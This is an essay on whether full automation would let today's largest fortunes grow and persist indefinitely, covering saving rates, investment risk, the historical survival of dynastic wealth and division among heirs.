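Economists often simplify by assuming that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. A family living off its capital then spends a fraction of its wealth equal to its discount rate every year, and its wealth grows at the return minus that rate. With a return of 5 per cent, families with discount rates of 0.5 and 2.5 per cent save 90 and 50 per cent of their income, like the savers in the earlier example. If the return rises to 30 per cent, their saving rates rise to 98 and 92 per cent. Their fortunes then grow by 29.5 and 27.5 per cent a year, so the gap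 between their growth rates is still 2 points.

The difference between 38 years and 230 therefore depends on whether owners keep spending the same fraction of their income or of their wealth as they get richer. If they spend a fixed fraction of income, high returns greatly speed up concentration. If they spend a fixed fraction of wealth, high returns make everyone richer faster but do not speed up concentration. Trammell and Patel's warning about a rapid spiral fits the first case better. Nobody has observed how people would save at returns of 30 per cent, and families could differ.

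### Owners who never tire of accumulating

Compound interest has existed for a very long time, yet the most patient families have not come to own the world. Spending sprees, wars and other shocks broke up many fortunes. More fundamentally, most of what the world produces has depended on people, and no owner can decide what the next generation will be able to do, what it will want, or whom it will work for. Someone who owned 1 per cent of the world's capital a thousand years ago had little control over the skills and loyalties of people alive a century later.

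Machines are much easier to keep hold of. Whoever owns a robot factory can own the robots it makes and the factories they build, so a share of today's resources could translate directly into a share of tomorrow's. If this comes to apply to nearly all productive resources, a fortune held when machines take over production could matter for far longer than any past fortune.

Such a world would favour owners whose wish for more capital never fades. On Patel's podcast, Trammell distinguished this wish from a taste for human company. Of two equally rich people, one might want a human therapist while the other is happy with an AI. They still have much the same reason to save if extra machines lose their appeal equally quickly for both. A lasting difference in saving arises if one of them always wants more, perhaps to explore the universe or vastly expand their own mind.

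Patel thinks some of today's richest people already behave this way. Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors, but he keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which he controls and which builds data centres with money it could pay out. Elon Musk talks about putting machines on the moon to launch material into space. These examples show that such people exist, but founders may also keep their shares to retain control, and we can't infer from a few decades of reinvestment what their grandchildren will do.

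Imas, who thinks few people want capital for its own sake, added that the rich would have more reason to spend if the return dropped. Owners who save for the return would then accumulate wealth more slowly. An owner who wants capital for its own sake would keep saving, and would gain on the others faster as they began to spend.

Wealth might accumulate with AI-run firms or AIs instead of people. Patel suggested that if AI-run firms compete, those that reinvest the most will make up a growing part of the economy, whatever their designers intended. A reader commenting under Trammell and Patel's essay argued that AIs will probably end up owning the capital, because rapid change keeps creating new forms of capital and AIs will know more than human investors about which ones to buy. On this view, the heirs of today's rich lose their share along with everyone else. The argument requires AIs to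 own property or control it in practice. If they only advise human owners, their better information raises the owners' returns.

### Whether the rich save more

Wealth can become more concentrated even if the biggest savers don't start out rich. People who persistently save more than others, for whatever reason, will eventually be among the rich. But if today's rich are also the biggest savers, today's wealth ranking is more likely to last.

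Studies find that richer people save a larger share of their income. Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes reported in 2004 that saving rates rise with lifetime income, which is a better guide than a single year's income because people tend to save part of what they earn in an unusually good year. Fagereng and colleagues found in 2019 that saving rates also rise with wealth among Norwegian households whose assets exceed their debts. They used administrative records, which don't depend on people remembering what they saved.

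The economists Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi found that the tenth of Americans with the highest incomes save at a much higher rate than the other 90 per cent, and that their saving rate has also been growing faster, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Saving Glut of the Rich*. Brendler and Kuhn (2025) found that high-income American households also build up more wealth for each dollar they earn, so their higher incomes explain only part of their lead in wealth.

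The size of the difference is less certain. Researchers often estimate saving by comparing the wealth of, say, the middle tenth of households in one year with that of the middle tenth in a later year. But these are not the same households. Suppose the middle group consists of two families with $100,000 each. One of them saves $50,000 and moves up, and a family that has fallen from $150,000 to $100,000 takes its place. The group's wealth hasn't changed, so the method records no saving, although the two original families saved an average of $25,000.

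Van Langenhove (2026), in *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States*, corrected for this with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that follows the same American families over time. The usual method underestimated saving rates by more than 100 per cent across most of the wealth distribution and exaggerated how much they differ between rich and poor. The correction was smallest for the richest tenth, because households already at the top have less room to move up. Forecasts that take the growth gap from the older estimates will probably overstate how fast wealth concentrates.

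Why the rich save so much also matters, because some reasons would persist after automation and others might not. Piketty argues that they need to spend a smaller share of their income on necessities. Trammell and Patel doubt that this is the main reason, since richer people save at higher rates even among those far above subsistence.

Ma and Toda (2021), in *A Theory of the Saving Rate of the Rich*, offer an explanation that requires no special love of wealth. Economists usually assume that someone who becomes twice as rich will want the same plan on twice the scale, and this seems to imply that saving rates level off as people get richer. Ma and Toda proved that they can level off at 100 per cent. In the simplest version of their model, the fraction of wealth that a very rich person spends each year approaches

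1 − (β × E[R^(1 − γ)])^(1/γ)

Here β is the weight the person gives to next year's satisfaction compared with this year's, R is what a dollar turns into after a year, E means the average over possible returns, and γ measures how much the person dislikes risk. If β × E[R^(1 − γ)] is 1 or more, the fraction is zero.

Suppose β is 0.95 and a dollar invested for a year is equally likely to become $1.22 or 86 cents. A very rich person with γ = 2 spends about 3 per cent of their wealth each year. For a more cautious person with γ = 4, the share spent falls towards zero as wealth grows. Wages cushion an ordinary saver against bad years but are too small to offset losses on a huge fortune, so a cautious owner who fears a run of losses saves nearly everything.

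When Ma and Toda fitted a fuller version of the model to the American economy, this happened once γ was above about 3, which they regard as moderate. The fitted model also produced roughly the concentration of wealth found in the data. It takes returns as given, so it doesn't show what would happen to the whole economy if every rich person behaved this way. But it does mean that caution alone could lead a dynasty to behave like an insatiable accumulator.

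### Whether the rich earn more

A higher return widens the growth gap just as a higher saving rate does. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's study of American university endowments, the investment funds that help pay for universities. Between 1980 and 2010, returns rose with a fund's initial size, and the largest funds earned unusually high returns. Piketty attributes this to the advantages of size. Endowments suit this question because they last a long time and do similar things at very different sizes. But rich universities may also have better-connected alumni or more able trustees, so size may not explain the whole difference.

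Good investment advice costs about the same for a large fortune as for a small one. An adviser who costs $1 million a year would take 10 per cent of a $10 million fortune but only 0.01 per cent of a $10 billion one. In the frozen world scenario, Alexander assumes that AI removes this advantage of the rich by giving everyone roughly the same adviser. Trammell and Patel assume only that people with the same budget get the same advice, so a billionaire could still pay for far more computing than a schoolteacher. If the extra analysis found even slightly better investments, the billionaire's share of all wealth would keep growing.

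They do expect the advantage from inside knowledge to fade. A trading firm might do better than others at first by using what it has learned over decades, but that knowledge would go out of date as the economy changed. They point out that the Knights Templar were big investors in their day but would hardly be especially good at using AI.

A bigger obstacle is that small savers can't buy shares in many of the fastest-growing firms. New companies often do most of their growing while still private, when only founders, early employees and a few large investors can own them. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. They attribute the rise mainly to intangible assets such as software and unpublished research. Outsiders find these hard to value, and a firm that explained them well enough to convince the public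 would also reveal them to its competitors.

They add that extreme inequality could itself discourage firms from going public. Listing on a stock exchange lets a firm reach more investors, but it is expensive. If a few people held nearly all the money, a firm could raise money from them directly.

How much investors lose by being unable to buy private firms depends on how much more those firms return. Suppose listed firms return 5 per cent a year, private firms return 10 per cent, and nobody spends anything. An investor who holds the whole market, 19 per cent of it private, earns 5.95 per cent, less than a point more than someone who can buy only listed shares. With that lead, an owner with 1 per cent of all wealth would need more than 480 years to reach half. An owner who could put everything into private firms would be 5 points ahead and need about 92 years. Ordinary savers therefore lose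 much less ground to people who own a slice of everything than to people who can pick out the private firms that will succeed.

Picking the companies that will profit most from a new technology is difficult. Astral Codex Ten gives the examples of IBM, which failed to get rich from the computing revolution, and Yahoo, which failed to get rich from the internet. Trammell and Patel say the benefits of railways went mostly to people who bought and sold the goods the trains carried. If AI follows the same pattern, much of the gain will go to firms that use it, and many of those are already publicly traded.

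On his podcast in June 2026, Patel argued that this difficulty helps explain why the Rockefellers don't own everything. He suggested that the heirs might be trillionaires by now if the family had been able to buy a slice of the whole economy and leave it to grow. But index funds, which hold a small piece of every large listed firm, didn't exist. A few firms account for most of the value created over the past century, and a family that missed them fell behind. Patel worried that private AI companies were making it hard to own a slice of everything again.

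Trammell was more optimistic. Excluding tiny firms, well under 20 per cent of the value of American companies was private, and he thought OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long. AI might also make the paperwork of listing cheaper. He guessed that buying a share of the whole economy would keep getting easier despite the recent reversal.

Easier indexing would help small savers and also make large fortunes safer, because an heir with no talent for business could own a slice of everything and stop worrying about which companies will fail. But the heir's share of total wealth would still depend on saving. It would grow if the heir reinvested all the income while others spent some of theirs, shrink if the heir spent it all while others saved, and stay constant if the heir saved at the average rate.

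Imas gave another reason the gains might spread. If freely available AI models stay only six to nine months behind the best private ones, he said, every firm will soon have nearly the best technology, and an ordinary index fund will capture much of the benefit. He compared this to electricity, where most of the value went to users, rather than social media, where the platforms kept it.

### Risk, and who is left at the end

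The fortunes of two dynasties with the same saving rate and investment options can still diverge if one takes more risk. More risk raises the average return, but a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. A fortune that gains 40 per cent one year and loses 40 per cent the next ends at 84 per cent of where it started, even though its average return was zero.

The Kelly rule gives the amount of risk that makes a fortune grow fastest in the long run. Suppose an owner can choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Let m be the risky asset's average return in excess of the safe one, let v be its volatility, the typical size of its yearly swings, and let f be the fraction of the fortune invested in it. Over many years the fortune typically grows at about

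safe return + f × m − ½ × f² × v²

The last term is the growth lost to the swings. It rises with the square of f, so doubling f quadruples the loss. Growth is fastest when f = m/v².

If the excess return is 10 per cent and the volatility 40 per cent, the best fraction is 0.10/0.16, or 62.5 per cent. The fortune then typically grows 3.1 percentage points a year faster than the safe asset. The table compares other choices. An owner with 200 per cent in the risky asset has borrowed an amount equal to the fortune and invested both.

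| Invested in the risky asset | Growth of the average outcome, in points a year above the safe asset | Growth of the typical outcome, in points a year above the safe asset |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 62.5% | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 2 |
| 125% | 12.5 | 0 |
| 200% | 20 | −12 |

The average outcome is higher than the typical one because a tiny number of very lucky risk-takers raise the average. An owner who borrows to double their investment has the highest average outcome but almost certainly ends up with nearly nothing.

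Because of those 3.1 points, an owner who follows the Kelly rule could spend about 3 per cent of the fortune every year and still keep pace with a miser who holds only the safe asset and spends nothing. If the Kelly investor started with 1 per cent of all wealth, misers held the rest, and everyone reinvested everything, the Kelly investor would typically own half of all wealth after about 147 years.

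Trammell and Patel state that if everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, and at least some people invest in roughly the Kelly way, it becomes almost certain over time that those people will own almost everything. If the rich can also buy better investments, the group narrows to those who were richest at the start. People who take too little risk eventually lose their share of wealth as surely as those who take too much. This doesn't mean that investing in the Kelly way is best for everyone, since some investors would be happier with less risk and a smaller share.

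A reckless investor can stay ahead of a more careful one for a long time. The owner in the example who used debt to double their investment still has about a 19 per cent chance of being ahead of the Kelly investor after ten years. The chance falls to under 3 per cent after fifty years and about 0.3 per cent after a hundred. If many people gamble, some will be at the top of the rich list at any given moment, and most of those will later drop off it.

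Many founders are in a similar position without borrowing, because they keep nearly all their wealth in one company. If its shares have a volatility of 60 per cent and the same 10 per cent excess return, the founder's fortune typically falls behind the safe asset by 8 percentage points a year. To hold a large share of the world's wealth for generations, the family has to sell most of its shares in the company.

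Trammell and Patel give the opposite advice to people who start with little but want a noticeable share of the world's wealth. They say such people should take unusual risks because ordinary prudence won't get them there, but warn that "you will probably go bust".

Following the Kelly rule is uncomfortable even for the rich. An owner in this example who follows it exactly has an even chance of seeing the fortune fall at some point to half its starting size, measured against the safe asset, and a one-in-ten chance of seeing it fall to a tenth. The owner's heirs would have to go through such losses without selling in a panic or betting more to win the money back, which is one reason a dynasty might want to limit its heirs' control of the fortune.

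## What has broken up large fortunes so far

Heirs can lose a fortune by panicking or gambling, but also by splurging, when one generation spends what earlier ones saved. Trammell and Patel regard splurging as an important limit on how long family fortunes have lasted and how large they have grown compared with others. They write that "in an automated world, it will be the only limitation."

If so, an owner who kept heirs from overspending could hold on to a share of the world's wealth indefinitely. The sentence can't be quite literal, because the same essay warns that reckless investors go bust and recommends a heavy tax on capital. But it raises the question of how many of the things that ended past fortunes depended on people having to work, and history can help answer that.

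### Why families rise and fall while inequality stays

Economists often explain the distribution of wealth with random-growth models. In these models, each fortune grows at a rate that depends partly on luck, some fortunes collapse, and newcomers start small. Families keep moving up and down the ranking, but the overall distribution eventually stops changing. Its upper end follows a Pareto distribution, or power law, in which the fraction of people who own more than x is proportional to x^(−ζ). If ζ (zeta) is 2, a quarter as many people own more than $20 million as own more than $10 million. If ζ is 1.2, 44 per cent as many do. A smaller ζ means that the very richest own a larger share of total wealth.

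Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021), in *Uneven Growth*, built an especially simple model of this kind. Households earn wages, save, and all get the same return. Every year each household runs a small risk of a dissipation shock, which makes it consume everything it owns and start again with only its wage. The shock stands for events such as a death without a bequest, a generation that doesn't care about its heirs, or an investment that becomes worthless. The richest households are those that have gone longest without a shock.

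Suppose a fortune grows at a rate G and has a yearly chance p of a shock. After t years a fraction e^(−pt) of fortunes have escaped every shock, and each of these is e^(Gt) times its starting size. The fraction of fortunes more than x times their starting size is therefore x^(−p/G), so ζ is p/G. Moll and colleagues measure inequality at the top by the inverse of ζ:

1/ζ = G/p, where G = (r − ρ)/η

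Here r is the return on wealth and ρ is the discount rate, which includes the chance of a shock because people who may lose everything have less reason to wait. The last symbol, η, measures how much households dislike uneven spending over time. If η is 1, a fortune grows at the return minus the discount rate. (Wealth here includes the present value of future wages, so that even a household with no savings has something to start from.)

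If fortunes grow 2 per cent a year faster than wages and 4 per cent of them suffer a shock each year, 1/ζ is 0.5 and the richest 1 per cent hold 10 per cent of all wealth. If only 2.5 per cent suffer a shock, 1/ζ is 0.8 and the richest 1 per cent hold 40 per cent. If 2 per cent or fewer do, the distribution never stabilises, and the richest 1 per cent's share keeps rising towards 100 per cent.

But in an economy that needs workers, growth would not stay at 2 per cent as shocks became rarer. Total capital is steady only if savers add as much each year as the shocks remove, so

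G × (capital + value of future wages) = p × capital

G/p is therefore capital's share of total wealth, which equals the net capital share (the share of income that goes to capital after depreciation). If shocks become half as common, people accumulate more capital, the return falls, and G also falls by half. In the simplest case, where machines don't wear out, inequality doesn't change, but the families at the top stay there twice as long on average. Without any shocks, whatever inequality the economy starts with persists in the model.

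Automation raises capital's share of income, which concentrates income at the top. If everyone earned the same wage, the richest fraction q would receive a share q^(1 − α) of all income, where α is the net capital share.

| Net capital share | Share of all income going to the richest 1% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% |
| 40% | 6% |
| 70% | 25% |
| 90% | 63% |
| 99% | 95% |

The first row is far too equal to describe the United States, although Moll and colleagues put the net capital share at about 20 per cent. Their measure of inequality at the top, 1/ζ, is about 0.7 for actual wealth. Steady saving with occasional disasters can't produce that much inequality, but the researchers could match it by also letting investors' returns vary at random. This also raised turnover at the top, because lucky investors got there quickly and unlucky ones dropped out.

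### When nobody can start again

Households in this model can always recover from a shock by saving from their wages. Under full automation, a family without capital would have almost nothing to save from. Trammell and Patel conclude that neither the splurger nor the heirs could then ever really recover.

When an heir spends a fortune on yachts and parties today, part of the money goes to shipbuilders and cooks. In an automated economy, that part would go to whoever owned the machines that did their work. Overspending would still ruin families, but each ruin would leave the world's wealth in fewer hands. If 10,000 equal dynasties lived on capital alone, and each had a 4 per cent chance a year of losing everything, about 180 would be left after a century and three or four after two centuries.

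Fiaschi and Marsili (2018), in *Economic interactions and the distribution of wealth*, studied the same problem without sudden disasters. In their model, households invest in firms whose productivity varies at random. If capital can sustain growth by itself, the wage shrinks towards zero relative to wealth. Households' relative wealth then depends only on luck in their investments and a tax on capital income, which the government shares out equally. Relative wealth settles into a Pareto distribution if there is such a tax, but otherwise fortunes become ever more unequal.

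Luck alone can concentrate wealth quickly. Suppose everyone starts with the same amount, saves at the same rate and earns the same average return, but each fortune's growth varies independently, with a volatility of 20 per cent a year. The luckiest 1 per cent would own 9 per cent of all wealth after 25 years, 37 per cent after a century and 69 per cent after two centuries. If everyone diversified enough to cut the volatility to 5 per cent, the luckiest 1 per cent would own only about 5 per cent after two centuries. Index funds would therefore slow this kind of concentration.

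A modest tax stops the drift. If the return is 10 per cent, households save half their income and the tax rate is 20 per cent, the tax closes 1 per cent of the gap between each household's wealth and the average every year. With 20 per cent volatility, ζ settles at 1.5. Fiaschi and Marsili assume that the tax doesn't change how much people save, which is doubtful, but the result doesn't require anyone to overspend.

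### How long American fortunes have lasted

The best-known evidence on the survival of fortunes comes from the Forbes 400, the magazine's list of the richest Americans, published yearly since 1982. *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (Arnott, Bernstein and Wu, 2015) follows the people on the first list and their descendants until 2014. Only 34 of the original people were still on the list, as expected given that their average age in 1982 was 62. Counting relatives with the same surname, 69 of the 297 original families remained, and they held 39 per cent of the wealth on the list. Families who had joined since 1982 held the rest.

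The 69 families still on the list had multiplied their wealth 13-fold. A portfolio of 60 per cent shares and 40 per cent bonds, with no tax or spending, would have grown 28-fold. Arnott and colleagues call this an 11 per cent real return, but their figures for shares over the same period suggest that it includes inflation. They estimate that the wealth of all 297 families grew about sixfold, counting each family only until it left the list.

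Sixfold growth over 32 years is about 5.9 per cent a year, so the families fell about 5 percentage points a year behind the portfolio. Arnott and colleagues name ten possible drains on wealth, including spending, fees, taxes, legal battles, charity, bad investments and children. As an illustration, if each of the ten took 1 per cent a year, a fortune earning 5 per cent would halve every 14 years. Their data can't show how much of the gap came from lavish spending.

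Many of the families that dropped off the Forbes 400 were probably still very rich, and their wealth had simply grown more slowly than the newcomers'. The smallest fortune on the list rose about 20-fold, from $75 million in 1982 to $1.52 billion in 2014. A family whose wealth grew sixfold over that period would have dropped out unless it had started with more than $250 million, even though output per person in the United States only quadrupled. The economist Larry Summers, quoted in Econlib (2014), observed that most of the 1982 members would have qualified for the 2012 list if their wealth had grown by 4 per cent a year after inflation.

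Older fortunes fared worse. The ten richest families of 1918 lost half their wealth relative to output per person about every 13 years until they dropped off later lists. Arnott and colleagues estimate that the fortunes of the richest families of 1930, 1957 and 1968 halved every 10, 13 and 8 years by the same measure. These figures are rough because the researchers had to guess how much a family owned when it disappeared from the lists, and they lost track of daughters who married and dropped the family name. A family in the top ten is also often near its peak. Still, the Rockefellers' wealth fell from nearly 2 million times output per person in 1918 to 51,000 times in 2014, though the later figure counts only the one member still on the list.

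Victor Haghani and James White's *The Missing Billionaires* compares the wealth of such families with what they could have had. There were about 4,000 American millionaires in 1900, according to Goodkind's *The very rich are often bad investors. Here's why*. A family that had $5 million then, invested it in the whole stock market and spent 2 per cent of its wealth a year would now have $16 billion. If a quarter of the millionaires had done the same, there would be about 16,000 billionaire households, but there were only about 730 billionaires, and almost none had inherited long-standing wealth. Fewer than 10 per cent of today's American billionaires descend from members of the 1982 Forbes list, according to Morningstar's *Preserving wealth through generations is hard*.

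Haghani and White put less blame on spending than one might expect. According to Breen (2023), they think the families' investments were poorly diversified, expensive and too risky for the amount the families were spending. A spending rate that is safe for a steady portfolio can exhaust one that falls by half in a bad year.

The comparison overstates what rich families could have earned. Turning $5 million into $16 billion requires a return of about 9 per cent a year, before spending, for over 120 years. Nobody in 1900 could buy an index fund, or know that American shares would do so well. If a thousand families had accumulated $16 billion each, their extra capital would have lowered the return, because there would have been more capital for the same number of workers.

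In *The Gilded Age and Beyond*, Kalsi and Ward (2025) linked American census records from 1850 to 1940, tracing nearly 15 million people to their grandparents. They measured wealth by property values or, in years when the census didn't record those, by whether a household had several live-in servants. Seventy-two per cent of people in the top 1 per cent had left it ten years later, and 93 per cent of the grandchildren of men in the top 1 per cent were outside it.

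Census takers made mistakes and property isn't the same as total wealth, so the true turnover may have been lower. But better data from Norway also show high turnover. Kalsi and Ward calculate from another team's figures that only 17 per cent of Norwegians in the top 1 per cent were still there decades later. Among those who began in the top 0.1 per cent, 62 per cent were still in the top 1 per cent. This suggests that larger fortunes are safer, but the data follow people over their own lives, so they are weak evidence about heirs.

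Turnover among the very richest Americans also seems to be slowing. Fernholz and Hagler (2024), in *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, treated parents, spouses and children as one family and compared the rankings of the top 200 families five years apart. The correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to more than 0.7 after 2010, and fewer new families entered the top 50 and top 100. These changes may instead reflect a more accurate list or fewer deaths among its members. If the slowdown is real, it began long before machines could replace most workers.

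### Advantages that last for centuries

Studies of surnames seem to contradict all this. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, matched the surnames in a 1427 tax survey of Florence with those in the city's 2011 tax records. People whose namesakes were at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 now earn about 5 per cent more than those whose namesakes were at the 10th. The same comparison for property wealth gives a 12 per cent difference. They also reassigned surnames at random, which confirmed that the real ones carried information.

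The 5 per cent difference has lasted for about 20 generations. The elasticity of today's earnings with respect to those of 1427 is about 0.04, so people whose ancestors earned 1 per cent more in 1427 are predicted to earn 0.04 per cent more today. If persistence had been the same in every generation, each would have had to pass on about 85 per cent of its relative advantage. If each had passed on 50 per cent, the elasticity would be about one in a million. Barone and Mocetti think persistence was much stronger in the 15th century than it is today, which would explain part of the result.

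In *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858–2012*, Clark and Cummins (2014) recorded the wealth at death of 18,869 people with rare surnames. Families' wealth was still correlated five generations apart, and they estimate an underlying elasticity of wealth between generations of 0.70 to 0.75. Barone and Mocetti question such high figures. They point out that the method relies on surnames from the elite and the underclass, so it may mostly measure the lasting advantages of particular groups, and that other researchers haven't confirmed some of Clark's predictions.

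Even if Clark and Cummins are right, great fortunes don't last. With an elasticity of 0.70 to 0.75, the children of a family with 100 times the typical level of wealth will typically have 25 to 32 times that level, its great-grandchildren 5 to 7 times, and their grandchildren 2 to 3 times. The family falls off any list of the richest within a lifetime or two, but a century and a half later its descendants are still better off than most people.

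Kalsi and Ward found that most grandchildren of men in the top 1 per cent had dropped out of it, but 7 per cent were still there, seven times as many as chance would produce. Among those whose grandfather had been in the top 0.1 per cent, 13.5 per cent were in the top 1 per cent, compared with 4 per cent of those whose grandfather had been at the 98th percentile.

Studies of surnames measure more than inherited money, because families also pass on education, contacts and professions. Barone and Mocetti found that Florentines today are more likely to be in certain elite occupations if people with their surname were in them in 1427. Trammell and Patel expect these channels to fade once work no longer pays, so that a child's economic position would depend on the parents' wealth per child and how much of it they pass on. The long persistence of status in Florence is therefore not evidence that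 fortunes will last after automation. A family that lost its money might even fall further than it would now, because its education and contacts would no longer help it earn more.

### Which dangers would remain

The table assumes that machines can do all the work and that people still own them.

| What broke up fortunes | After full automation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overspending | Remains | An heir who controls the capital can still spend it, and has no wage to rebuild with. |
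| Bad investments | Weaker | Good advice becomes cheap, but owners can still choose to bet too much on one company. |
| No way to own an index | Mostly gone already | Funds now hold every large listed company, though many young companies are still private. |
| New founders | Much weaker | The machines that start new companies would belong to existing owners. |
| Division among heirs | Remains | Each heir gets a smaller share unless the family keeps the fortune together. |
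| War | Remains | Armies can destroy or seize machines, though owners can spread them across countries. |
| Inflation | Weak | It hurts holders of cash and bonds, but machines and land keep producing. |
| Confiscation | Remains | It depends on who holds political power. |

Most of the wealth on the 2014 list belonged to families who hadn't been there in 1982, and newcomers had seldom inherited their fortunes. In *Family, Education, and Sources of Wealth Among the Richest Americans, 1982-2012*, Kaplan and Rauh found that recent members were more likely to have started their own businesses and less likely to have grown up wealthy than members in earlier decades. Rudolf argues that this route to the top would close if investors could buy machines with the talents of founders.

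A family that owned only an old company could still lose everything to a new competitor. Until full automation arrives, founders can keep displacing the rich, so today's richest people may no longer be the richest by then.

Owners would still make bad investments after automation, because they could ignore good advice even if it were cheap. The Japanese businessman Yoshiaki Tsutsumi topped the Forbes world list in 1987 with $20 billion and had $1.2 billion in 2006, according to the Washington Examiner's *Piketty's erroneous data*. An owner whose wealth is all in one company or one country's property can still lose a similar share of it.

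Higher returns also make it harder to overspend. At a 5 per cent return, an heir who spends 7 per cent of the fortune a year slowly uses it up. At 30 per cent, the same heir's fortune grows by 23 per cent a year, though it still falls behind the fortunes of owners who spend 2 per cent. To break it up, the heir would have to spend an enormous share of it or give it away.

Division among heirs makes each person's fortune smaller even if nobody wastes anything. It matters less if a trust holds the wealth for the whole family. In Britain some estates have stayed whole for centuries, and the Howards, the Dukes of Norfolk, have been among the richest families for over 500 years. American Heritage attributes the quicker disappearance of American fortunes mainly to laws and customs that don't favour passing them on intact.

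War and confiscation could do more lasting damage to rich families after full automation. Kalsi and Ward found that rich Southerners were less likely than rich Northerners to fall out of the top before the American Civil War, and more likely to afterwards. Yet other studies they cite show that elites have often recovered from wars and revolutions. A dispossessed family still had its education and could use it to earn its way back. Under full automation, a family that lost its machines would have lost nearly everything that could make it rich again.

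A war that destroyed the same proportion of every owner's machines would leave their shares of wealth unchanged. The surviving owners could also rebuild faster than after past wars, because they wouldn't need workers. To break up concentrated ownership, a war or a government would have to take a larger share from the largest owners than from everyone else, and pass it to people outside that group.

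Even without overspending, a fortune could still be broken up by excessive risk, division among heirs, war or confiscation, though none of these is certain to come soon. As an illustration, suppose that each year a fortune has a 2 per cent chance of being lost to overspending, a 1 per cent chance of being lost to a ruinous investment and a 0.5 per cent chance of being lost to war or confiscation. It would last about 29 years on average, with a chance of about one in 1,100 of surviving two centuries. If the family could rule out overspending, the average would rise to 67 years and the chance of surviving two centuries to 5 per cent. If it could also avoid ruinous investments, the average would be 200 years and the chance 37 per cent.

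## Gifts, bequests and family size

Even a fortune that escapes every disaster changes hands when its owner dies. Today much wealth also passes from old to young by sale. Young people save part of their wages and buy shares, houses and pension claims from older people, who spend the money in retirement. Someone whose parents leave them nothing can therefore still own a fair amount by age 60. The capital that older people have built up also raises younger people's wages by making their work more productive.

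### Why the young could no longer buy in

This works only while wages are large compared with wealth. Suppose total wealth is worth five years' income and workers save all their wages. If they receive three-quarters of income, they could buy 15 per cent of all wealth with a year's wages. If they receive 5 per cent, they could buy only 1 per cent.

Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, modeled a milder version of the problem, in which people live for two periods. The young do unskilled work, spend half their wage, and invest the rest in machines and in their own skills. The old live off those investments and leave no bequests. Machines compete with the young but need skilled older people to run them.

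When the machines unexpectedly become ten times as productive, the wage of the young falls from 5.1 units to 2.5, while the old prosper. Because the young save less, the next generation starts with fewer machines and fewer skills, and the wage settles at 2.0. Every later generation is worse off than if the machines had never improved, even though the economy produces 25 per cent more. But if the government takes about a fifth of the machines from the old at the start and pays the machines' earnings to the young, every generation gains.

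*Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) presents a later model with less pessimistic results for large advances. In it, better robots are more likely to hurt the young when people save little, but a big improvement can leave later generations better off even where a small one would harm them.

In the 2012 model, capital shrinks because only wage earners save, which is unrealistic if rich owners reinvest. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) let owners of machines and of AI workers save too. They define "breakaway" as the point at which these owners' savings are enough to pay for further automation. Before that point, automating too fast can cut off the funding for more automation, because workers lose the income they were saving from. Afterwards, automation can continue without workers' savings. Investors who expect wages to fall may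 start relying less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful.

Past breakaway, the capital stock can keep growing while the young buy hardly any of it. Their wealth then depends on Trammell and Patel's two factors, the parents' wealth per child and the fraction passed on. A couple with $10 million who leave everything to four children give each $2.5 million. A couple with $5 million who leave half to their only child and the rest to charity also give that child $2.5 million.

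### Division among heirs

Let a person's standing be their share of all the world's wealth. Suppose two parents own equal halves of a fortune, leave all of it to n children in equal parts, and are 30 years older than the children. Each child's standing, as a multiple of each parent's, is then

e^(growth gap × 30) × 2/n

As before, a growth gap of 2 points counts as 0.02. The table gives the multiple for several family sizes.

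| Children | No growth gap | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 3 points | Gap needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.70 | 4.92 | −2.3 points |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 2.46 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.64 | 1.4 points |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.23 | 2.3 points |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 4.6 points |

If a family's wealth grows 1 percentage point a year faster than everyone else's and it has four children in each generation, each heir has two-thirds of a parent's relative wealth. After three generations, that falls to 31 per cent of the original level. If the family's wealth grows 3 points faster, each heir is relatively richer than the parent, even with four children in every generation.

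The return on capital doesn't appear in the formula. If every fortune grows by 27 per cent a year, then after 30 years a couple's wealth has grown about 1,300-fold, and each of their four children is some 650 times as rich as either parent was. Each child still has only half a parent's standing, because everyone else's wealth has also grown 1,300-fold. A high return helps a large family keep its place only if it widens the growth gap, as it does when owners spend a fixed fraction of their income. In the earlier example, the wealth of the family that saved 90 per cent while others saved 50 per cent grew 2 percentage points a year faster than theirs at a 5 per cent return, and 12 points faster at 30 per cent. Each of four children would have 0.91 times a parent's standing in the first case and 18 times in the second.

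On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander treats division among heirs as most effective at dispersing fortunes when returns are low and families are large, and he expects extremely high returns just after the transition. But in the frozen world he is discussing, everyone earns the same return, so division reduces each heir's share of total wealth just as much at 1,000 per cent as at 1 per cent.

Alexander takes reproduction seriously for a different reason. With artificial wombs and robot nannies, a rich person could have thousands or millions of children, and some might want to. He still doubts that this would end inequality, since other plutocrats would keep their fortunes whole. That seems right. Dividing a fortune among an ordinary number of heirs is also slow. In his example of five generations with four children each, a $100 billion fortune that grew only as fast as everyone else's would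 still leave each great-great-great-grandchild the equivalent of $98 million today, though he pictures them as normal middle-class people.

The 2 in the formula is the average number of children per couple in the whole population. If every couple had four, each heir's share of the world's wealth would halve, but nobody would fall behind their contemporaries. Large families weaken the relative position of the rich only when the rich have more children than other people do.

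Marginal Revolution (2014) used similar arithmetic against Piketty. If wealth takes 35 years to double relative to the economy and each rich family has four children, wealth per heir doesn't rise. If the rich spend a fifth of their capital income, roughly three children are enough to hold it steady. The post treats large families as limiting dynastic wealth. Trammell and Patel draw the opposite lesson, that people with high birth rates won't own the future because their children will each own less. They add that if governments permanently capped how much richer than the median anyone could be, the most frugal families could no longer pull away, and the future would belong to those with the most descendants.

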